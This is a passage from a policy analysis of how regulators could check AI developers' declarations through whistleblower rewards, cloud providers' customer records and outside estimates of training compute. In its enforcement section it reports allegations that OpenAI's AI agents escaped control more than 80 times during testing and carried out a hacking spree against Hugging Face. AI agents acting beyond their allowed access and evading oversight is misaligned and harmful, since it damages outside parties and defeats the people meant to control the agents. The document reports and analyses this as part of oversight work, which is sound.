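EU law protects many more kinds of people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, applies to contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as to colleagues who help them. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their report is true and that the law covers it. Someone who reports dangerous but lawful behaviour may therefore have no protection. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for American companies in California, where a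 European court would struggle to get them their jobs back.

The main argument for paying whistleblowers is that protection from retaliation at best leaves them no better off than before they reported, and in practice many would struggle to find another job because there are so few frontier developers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), a study of large American corporate frauds, found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, and 14 percent elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards matter.

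An AI reward scheme could not just copy the SEC's percentages. A single fine at California's maximum of $1 million would fall just short of the SEC's threshold for a reward. Even if it qualified, 30 percent of it would be $300,000, which is less than a senior engineer at a frontier developer earns in a year, and few would risk their careers for that. A levy on developers could pay for larger rewards. Rewards can also attract weak claims, and if they grow with the penalty, an employee may gain by waiting until the harm is worse. Setting the reward independently of the penalty and reducing it with each month of delay would weaken the incentive to wait, but the authority would still need staff to sort through the claims.

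### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have fined a developer under an AI law for a false or missing declaration. The closest case came under European privacy law. In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including failing to notify the authority of a March 2023 data breach. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that the law required little more than a voluntary safety plan and honesty about following it. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm that it was investigating. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it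 was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reported.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach is the most serious challenge to a developer's honesty so far. The state served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued seven weeks later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026) reported the same allegations in *California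 sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. No court has tested them yet.

The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. METR's public list of incidents contains only 44 cases from all developers, though the two counts may use different definitions. If the figure of 80 is right, legal pressure has already revealed far more incidents than OpenAI's public reports did. But the pressure followed a breach that was already public, and the state says it still does not have the details.

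The head of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Merken and Scarcella note that the Federal Trade Commission could similarly pursue a company that misrepresented the safety of its AI systems. Such laws punish misleading the public. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. A misleading statement received by 400 people could therefore bring a penalty of $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for hiding an incident from the state.

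## Cloud providers' customer records as a cross-check

Cloud providers' records could help detect false declarations about training compute, because providers have to measure each customer's use to bill for it. If the law required providers to report their largest customers, a developer that wanted to hide a rented training run would need its provider to hide it too.

### The idea from banking

Governments have long used banks in this way. An American bank must establish who its customers are and who ultimately owns them, look more closely at risky customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for firms that rent out large amounts of computing power for AI. A provider would verify the identity and owners of any customer whose use approached a set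 threshold, keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile written by the government.

The threshold would be set in FLOP, which providers can estimate from the chip-hours they bill. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Suppose the developer with 10,000 chips rents them and the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, it would reach the first warning after about 14 days, the second after 23, and the threshold after 29. Few customers should get that far without the provider expecting it, since ordering thousands of chips usually involves negotiating with the provider's sales staff.

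One of Egan and Heim's aims was to close a gap in American export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains how providers could also check on developers in the United States. A provider would compare a customer's actual use with what the customer had declared. It could also refuse to supply chips for a large training run until the customer proved that it had notified the government.

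Banking also shows that a reporting duty can be useless without enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported. A law for cloud providers would therefore need penalties for them as well as for the developers they report on.

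### What the law requires in 2026

The United States came close to adopting part of this scheme. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* describes a rule the Commerce Department proposed on 29 January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities. They would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign customer that they knew could result in training a large AI model useful for malicious hacking, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*.

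AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers as not enacted. The rule would have implemented two executive orders, including the Biden order on AI that President Trump has revoked. It would have covered only foreign customers, so it would have provided no check on American developers.

The rules now in force are export controls, aimed mainly at China. According to Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, an advisory in May 2025 warned that a provider may need a licence to supply cloud services used to train models for Chinese-headquartered firms if it knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the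 Commerce Department that runs export controls, allowed officials to consider some chip exports to China case by case. The rule requires the buyer to screen remote users, and the applicant to list those based in, or with owners in, China, Russia and six other places.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including their direct and indirect owners, as quoted in *Commerce moves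 to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit equals 750 such chips. At 40 percent utilisation, 750 chips would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The limit therefore covers any customer that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

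The rule described in BIS (2026) will require data centres to find out who is behind their customers, which is the most expensive part of a know-your-customer scheme. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. But it does not set up regular reporting of customers' chip-hours, and it does not apply to computing power rented by American or European developers.

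Providers may not be free to volunteer the information either. In June 2026, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse by customers linked to American adversaries. Its sponsors say existing law prevents companies from disclosing customers' records to the government, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). If they are right, even a voluntary scheme needs legislation. This bill would not cover ordinary domestic customers.

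The EU AI Act does not make cloud providers confirm what developers tell the Commission about large training runs. Heim and colleagues point out that the EU requires large data centres to report their energy performance, but these reports do not show how much computing each customer did. China's rules on generative AI apply to whoever offers the AI service to the public. None of these laws routinely gives an authority a second account of a training run.

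### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers, large and small, to find out what they record.

| Kind of information | Does the provider have it? | Could a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing: type of chip, number of chips, hours | Yes | Hardly at all |
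| Groups of machines: power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
| Single machines: how busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
| The customer's code, data and training settings | Not normally | Not applicable |

The provider also knows how it has connected the machines. Training a large model normally takes thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, and would be much harder with the same number of chips on slow connections.

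Providers do not normally know what a customer is using the chips for, but they can make an informed guess. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little contact with the internet. A service answering users' questions constantly exchanges data with the outside world. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to tell apart from such a service, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it would for users.

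Software can sort computing jobs by these signs. In one set of experiments it identified different kinds of AI job with 95 percent accuracy, but the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms at a real provider. If a provider were running 1,000 large jobs, including 20 training runs that had to be declared, software that was wrong 5 percent of the time would flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 of the other 980. Those 68 alarms would be manageable if the provider began by questioning the customers, but not if every alarm went to the government as an accusation.

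Some providers offer "confidential computing", in which the chip hides the customer's work even from the provider. Heim and colleagues hope this technology could also let a customer prove a particular fact, such as which safety test it ran, without revealing anything else. They said in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated these methods in commercial use.

Customer records would reveal little about incidents, since an agent uses the same chips whether or not it misbehaves. But they could help trace an attack like the one on Hugging Face if the agents used a rented server, because the provider could look up who had rented it.

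### Comparing a declaration with a bill

Suppose a provider reports that it billed a developer for 50 million chip-hours last year, which is about 23,000 chips running for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and the authority assumes 40 percent utilisation:

FLOP per chip-hour = 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18

possible training compute = 50 million × 1.44 × 10^18 = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

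The developer has declared one training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have taken about 28 million chip-hours. The other 22 million need another explanation, such as serving users or running experiments.

A gap of this size is not suspicious in itself. Egan and Heim note that developers refine a model repeatedly, so their total compute use may be two to four times that of the training run. For this run, the total would be 8 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the rented chips could have supplied. But a dishonest developer could exploit the same uncertainty by using all 50 million chip-hours on one run of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, declaring 4 × 10^25 and describing the rest as experiments.

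The authority would need the provider's technical records to narrow the gap. If they showed that 14 million of the unexplained chip-hours went to machines in constant contact with the internet, those hours were probably used to serve users. The remaining 8 million could supply about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a second model above the EU threshold. If the provider had spread those hours over small groups of chips without fast connections between the groups, a second large model would be unlikely.

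Heim and colleagues stress that a customer's total use sets an upper limit on any single training run. The limit depends on the assumed utilisation. The developer in the example could not have reached California's threshold of 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilisation, but could have at 56 percent. An authority calculating this limit should therefore use the highest utilisation it thinks possible, or ask the provider how busy the chips were. It also needs to know whether the developer had chips elsewhere, because one provider's bill covers only the chips used there.

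Comparing cloud providers' customer records with developers' declarations is most useful for catching a developer that has declared nothing. An authority can ask why a company with 50 million chip-hours has not filed a declaration, even without knowing the exact utilisation. It would also learn of companies it had not expected to file. A false total would be harder to catch than a missing one, unless the error was large.

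### Splitting the work

When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began dividing larger sums among several accounts or days. A developer could likewise divide a training run among several cloud providers, or start training a model with one provider and then move it to another.

Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used for current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few companies can supply computing on that scale. The argument is weaker if the threshold is far below that level. With a threshold of 10^25, a developer could split a run of 4 × 10^25 among five providers.

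A lower threshold for providers would solve much of this problem. If they had to report every customer that used more than 10^24 FLOP, or about 700,000 chip-hours, the same developer would need more than 40 providers to avoid being reported. The authority would add up the reports for each customer and decide which totals mattered. It should also ask how many chips each customer had at once, as Heim and colleagues recommend, because a customer that rents a very large cluster briefly may be doing one stage of a longer run.

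Providers could compare customers to look for divided runs themselves, but American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what is allowed, and private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the others. Sending the reports to one authority would be simpler because the providers would not have to share anything with each other.

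Neither method works if the developer appears under different names. A reseller might buy 50 million chip-hours and sell 500,000 to each of 100 customers, none of which would reach the lower threshold. If one company secretly controlled 60 of them, it would have 30 million chip-hours, enough for a run of 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The reseller would therefore have to report its own customers and their owners. Egan and Heim note that shell companies have caused trouble for the US agency that enforces the banking rules, and they expect some AI customers to use them too. But investigators would have far fewer large customers to examine than their counterparts in banking do.

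### Privacy

Developers may object to their provider informing on them. The number of chip-hours doesn't reveal a model's code or data, but a competitor could use it to infer how large the next model will be. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could keep most records private and tell the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect customers but weaken the cross-check, because the provider would decide what was suspicious, and an authority that heard nothing could not tell whether the provider had looked. Routine reports on a few very large customers would be more useful, and would need to contain only names, owners, dates and chip-hours.

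Reports are harder to share across borders. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. The names and home addresses of a company's owners are personal data, though the chip-hours it rents usually are not. Heim and colleagues propose that an American provider with a customer in an allied country report to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government.

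### Providers that want their customers to succeed

A cloud provider's records are a poor check on a developer's reports if the provider shares the developer's interests. In 2024 Heim and colleagues warned that partners such as Microsoft and OpenAI, or Amazon and Anthropic, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit when the developer makes rapid progress. They recommended scrutinising these partnerships more closely and setting rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and suggested that a whistleblower scheme could help expose violations. Providers that broke the rules could lose their licences or their access to new chips.

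Collusion would still be harder than lying alone. If a chip-hour costs $2, a provider that left 22 million of them out of its report would have $44 million of revenue in its accounts with no reported usage to match. It could avoid this by recording the work as its own research. The authority could catch this only by checking the provider's total chip-hours as well as its bills. Heim and colleagues support a register of advanced chip sales, which would show how many chips a provider should have. A provider with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. It would have to account for all of them as rented, used by itself or idle, and power readings could help show whether the "idle" chips had been running.

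### Foreign clouds

A developer that does not want to be reported can rent chips in another country. Egan and Heim say that even a purely American scheme would have wide reach, because American technology companies own most of the world's largest data centres, but they expect that the United States would gradually lose customers if it acted alone. As a remedy, Heim and colleagues consider a club of countries that would supply advanced chips only to places with adequate oversight. They warn that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies led in making advanced chips.

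Such a club might bring in countries that want to host data centres, but it would do much less to reassure rivals about each other. The cross-check catches companies that deceive their own governments, but not companies whose governments help them deceive other states. If a Chinese developer rents chips from a Chinese provider, both answer to the same government, and Heim and colleagues note that Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work when directed. Beijing could make their reports agree. Chinese officials might have similar doubts about reports from an American provider and developer.

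### Developers that own their data centres

The method fails most completely when a developer uses its own chips, because no cloud provider has billing records for that use. In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited Google and Meta as examples of companies that ran data centres for their own use. They argue that such companies should have to keep the same records as providers with outside customers, so that they can't escape the rules by calling their computing internal. Egan and Heim think American officials would probably need new legal powers to require this.

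Internal records would still have some value. A company with several research teams has to decide which team gets which chips, and its engineers record these allocations for their own purposes, often before anyone has thought about a declaration. An inspector who arrived without much warning could compare these records with the declared total. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower schemes, and compare the problem to supervising corporations that run their own banks.

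However, the company would write both accounts that the inspector compared. For these developers, an authority would have to get its second figure from outside the company.

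## Estimating training compute from outside the company

Researchers have estimated training compute from outside the companies for years, because few developers publish it. One large set of estimates comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose public database covers more than 3,700 AI models. Epoch AI uses four kinds of evidence: the size of a model and its training data, the number of chips and how long they ran, the model's test scores or cost, and the data centres that hold the chips. An authority could check companies' declarations against the same evidence if it knew how large the errors in the estimates were.

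### How few developers publish a figure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, and only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they had used for the final training run of their main model. Both sell mainly to businesses. IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million and Writer at $7 million to $8 million, so neither model was close to the largest of the day. The developers thought to use the most compute disclosed the least about it. AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025.

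By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Only one developer, Inflection, had directly stated the total compute used to train one of them. For seven other models, Epoch AI could calculate the total from the size of the model and its training data. For another eight, it had too little information to give a figure and judged only that the model was probably above 10^25 FLOP. It also listed 22 models that it thought were below that level, though it could not rule out that they had reached it.

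Developers have also stopped publishing the numbers others could use to work out total training compute. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the training time for several of their most resource-intensive recent models.

### Parameters and training data

A language model reads its training data as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If outsiders know how many tokens the model read and how many parameters it has, they can use a simple formula:

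training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, explains where the 6 comes from. To process a token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

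Epoch AI prefers this method when it has both numbers, because counting chips usually requires guessing their utilisation. But many models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. If a model has 600 billion parameters and uses 40 billion for each token, an outsider who knew only the total would overestimate its compute by a factor of 15.

Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model by downloading it. The number of training tokens almost always comes from the developer, and outsiders cannot determine it from the finished model. A developer that wanted to halve its apparent compute could report half as many tokens as it used.

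### Chips and time

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. OpenAI wrote that training ImageGPT, an image model, took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. Epoch AI looked up the chip's peak speed, assumed 30 percent utilisation and estimated that the training used 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

For a frontier model, outsiders often have to estimate every number except the chip's speed. The table shows how an estimate changes for a developer believed to have used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second.

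| Case | Chips | Utilisation | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16,000 | 30% | 60 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Central | 20,000 | 40% | 90 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| High | 24,000 | 50% | 120 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The highest total is five times the lowest, although no input differs from its central value by more than a third. The three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a narrower range of about 3.6 × 10^25 to 9.3 × 10^25. But the errors may be related. If the number of chips and the dates both come from an executive trying to impress investors, the chip count and the training time calculated from the dates may both be too high.

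An authority could use this estimate to challenge a declaration of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a fifth of the lowest figure in the range. The whole range is also above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the developer would need to explain why if it had not notified the European Commission. But California's threshold of 10^26 falls inside the range, so the authority could not use the estimate to dispute a declaration of 9 × 10^25. The developer could even have used 1.2 × 10^26 and declared 4 × 10^25, since both figures are within the range.

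Uncertainty about utilisation could widen the range further. Epoch AI's guide gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs, but in an analysis of research and training costs it assumed 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. The range for reinforcement learning is lower because generating text uses the chips less efficiently. At 15 percent utilisation, the low case in the table would fall to about 1.2 × 10^25.

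The other uncertainty is the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit training in its cost analysis unless a developer says otherwise, but in its work on data centres it assumes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. If the developer in the table had used chips like the H100 with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, all three totals would double, and the central estimate would exceed California's threshold.

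Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be. It expects the true value to be within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate 90 percent of the time, within a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and within a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. Its guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the training time and hardware came from second-hand reports. A factor of 31 in either direction from 3 × 10^25 gives a range of about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26, which includes both the European and the Californian thresholds.

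### Test scores and cost

When a developer reveals almost nothing about how it trained a model, outsiders can still estimate the training compute from the model's test scores. For each of many standard tests, Epoch AI fits a curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the amount of compute that matches the new model's score on each curve, and takes the median of these estimates.

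Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the known figure was 7.9 × 10^24. For a Llama 3 model, the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25 and the known figure was 6.3 × 10^24. An official who relied on these estimates would have wrongly concluded that both models were above the EU threshold.

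Newer training methods have made test scores a poorer guide to compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that training models to reason let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. It thinks GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute. Someone using curves based on older models would have expected GPT-5 to have used more. Epoch AI does not estimate compute from test scores for reasoning models, which excludes many of the models an authority would most want to check.

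Outsiders can also estimate a model's training compute from its cost. After Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, Epoch AI estimated its training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Much of that range comes from the vagueness of Anthropic's figure. Even an exact cost of $30 million would leave some doubt, because it would buy 20 million chip-hours at $1.50 each but only 10 million at $3. Chips capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 percent utilisation, would perform between 1.4 × 10^25 and 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP in that time.

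### Satellite images and building permits

Data centres are hard to hide because they need so much cooling and power. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes its database of AI data centres, explains how researchers find a site and estimate what is inside it. They start with news reports, company announcements and other databases, then look for the buildings in satellite images. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. In one search, the researchers knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked for newly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

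The next step is to work out how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so cooling capacity gives a good idea of how much power the computers can draw. The number of chips follows from that:

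number of chips = power available to the computers ÷ power needed per chip

An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the total is about 1,450 watts when the chip's share of the server and networking equipment is included. A data centre with 100 megawatts available for computing could therefore power about 69,000 of these chips. In 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, they could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is twice California's threshold.

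Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power, in megawatts, to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Its cooling model gave between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figure where one was available. This test probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data. The method can also produce large errors if they misidentify the equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

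Other records can expose such mistakes. Local governments usually require permits for diesel generators, and the applications may give the number of generators and their power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources that put the power supply at 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. An independent team would find some of this work hard to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that another model, by the firm SemiAnalysis, is available only to paying customers.

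### Capacity that nobody has mapped

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of its sites are in the United States, though it has started to cover more of the world. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November report on Huawei's Horinger site in China. Permits are harder to find in some countries, and some buildings are hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

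Small sites are the most likely to escape notice. Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts may be missing and could together hold significant computing power. The developer with 20,000 chips would need only about 29 megawatts for its computers, and 35 to 41 megawatts for the whole site. It could therefore train a model well above the EU threshold at a site that outside observers had not identified.

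Chip sales can show how much computing capacity researchers have not located. Researchers convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed. Stanford HAI reports Epoch AI's estimate that the chips sold by the main designers had reached about 17.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If Epoch AI had located 79 percent of that capacity, the top of its range, about 3.6 million would still be unaccounted for. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, so the missing chips could train more than 100 such models at once. Most are probably doing ordinary work in ordinary data centres, but an authority could not tell that from sales figures.

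The missing capacity is likely to grow as sales rise. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 AI chips known as TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing on chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, and the paper warns that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could work together on a large run. Satellite images might show each building without revealing that they are connected. But to follow individual chips, inspectors would need serial numbers and access to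 the sites where the chips ended up. Today's sales estimates are instead based on revenue, financial filings and analysts' reports.

### What capacity does not show

A data centre's capacity sets a limit on how much training could have happened there, but that limit is useful only if it is close to what the developer declared. For the largest developers it is not. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

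| Developer | Chips in use (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

At 40 percent utilisation, 1.74 million H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours. An undeclared run of that size would use less than half of one percent of their annual capacity, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate of that capacity. The limit that chip count puts on training compute is much more informative for a small developer. A company with access to only 5,000 H100s cannot secretly have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

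The figures also cover every use of the chips. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and half for research and development, which includes training. Only part of the research half went to models that the company would have to declare. Epoch AI estimated earlier that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and less to final training runs. Someone who assumed that all of OpenAI's chips were training its next model would therefore greatly overestimate that model's compute.

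The company that owns a data centre may also not be the only one using it. SpaceX uses its data centres for its own models and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that Anthropic is paying $15 billion a year for access until May 2029. A satellite image of a SpaceX data centre cannot show whose model is running inside. Epoch AI says arrangements between AI companies and data centre owners are often secret. It also has trouble separating the chips used by Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab from those used elsewhere in their parent companies, which explains some of the wide ranges in the table.

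Heat and power readings would be of limited help. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images taken by drones to tell when a data centre has started operating, but the heat could come from training a model or from answering questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that it would be difficult to tell these uses apart by power consumption alone if a state were trying to disguise them. Baker and colleagues classify satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their main layers of verification, which include power meters inside data centres.

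### How good the estimates have been

The best test of an outside estimate is to publish it before the developer reveals the true figure. Developers of the largest models seldom make this possible, so evidence about accuracy comes from weaker tests. One is to hide known figures and check how closely a method estimates them, as Epoch AI did with test scores. This shows how well the method works for developers that publish their data, but developers that keep theirs secret may train models differently.

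Another test is to estimate the same model's training compute in two ways. Erben and colleagues found that the two main methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only models for which the information needed for both methods was available.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a harder case. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list uses test scores to estimate its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. It based the number of chips partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. At 40 percent utilisation, these ranges imply between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The two approaches agree only if the cluster was at the small end, the run was short and utilisation was about 20 percent. California's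 law was not yet in force, but an official could not have determined from this evidence whether GPT-4.5 exceeded its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because the estimate from test scores is below the threshold and the estimate from chips at 40 percent utilisation is above it.

Claude Opus 4 was also too close to the 10^26 FLOP threshold for an outside estimate to show which side it was on. Epoch AI thought Anthropic had probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train it. Of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list, only Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3 had a central estimate above 10^26. Grok-3's was 4.6 × 10^26, so the model would still have been above the threshold if the estimate had been three or four times too high.

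Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP can be checked roughly against a statement by Inflection. The company said that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. But Inflection had reported 10^25 FLOP for its previous, weaker model, so Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much. If so, GPT-4 must have used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch AI's estimate. The two figures are close, but Inflection was a competitor of OpenAI and may itself have relied on an outside estimate.

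The European Commission could run a much better test by requesting developers' exact compute figures, comparing them with estimates that outsiders had already published, and reporting the average error without revealing any company's total. Researchers would learn which methods work for closed models, but they would learn little about dishonest developers unless the Commission had first checked the declared figures itself.

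### How much still comes from the companies

An outside estimate of training compute is a useful check on the developer's own report only if the developer does not control the information behind the estimate, but much of that information comes from the developer.

| Input | Usual source | What outsiders can find without the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Developer's publications | The exact number if the model is open-weight |
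| Number of training tokens | Developer's publications | Very little |
| Number of chips | Company statements, permits and satellite images | A rough maximum for known sites |
| Length of the training run | Company statements and leaks | Roughly when a site began operating |
| Utilisation | Comparison with developers that publish it | Very little |
| Test scores | Developer's tests or independent ones | Scores for any model they can use |

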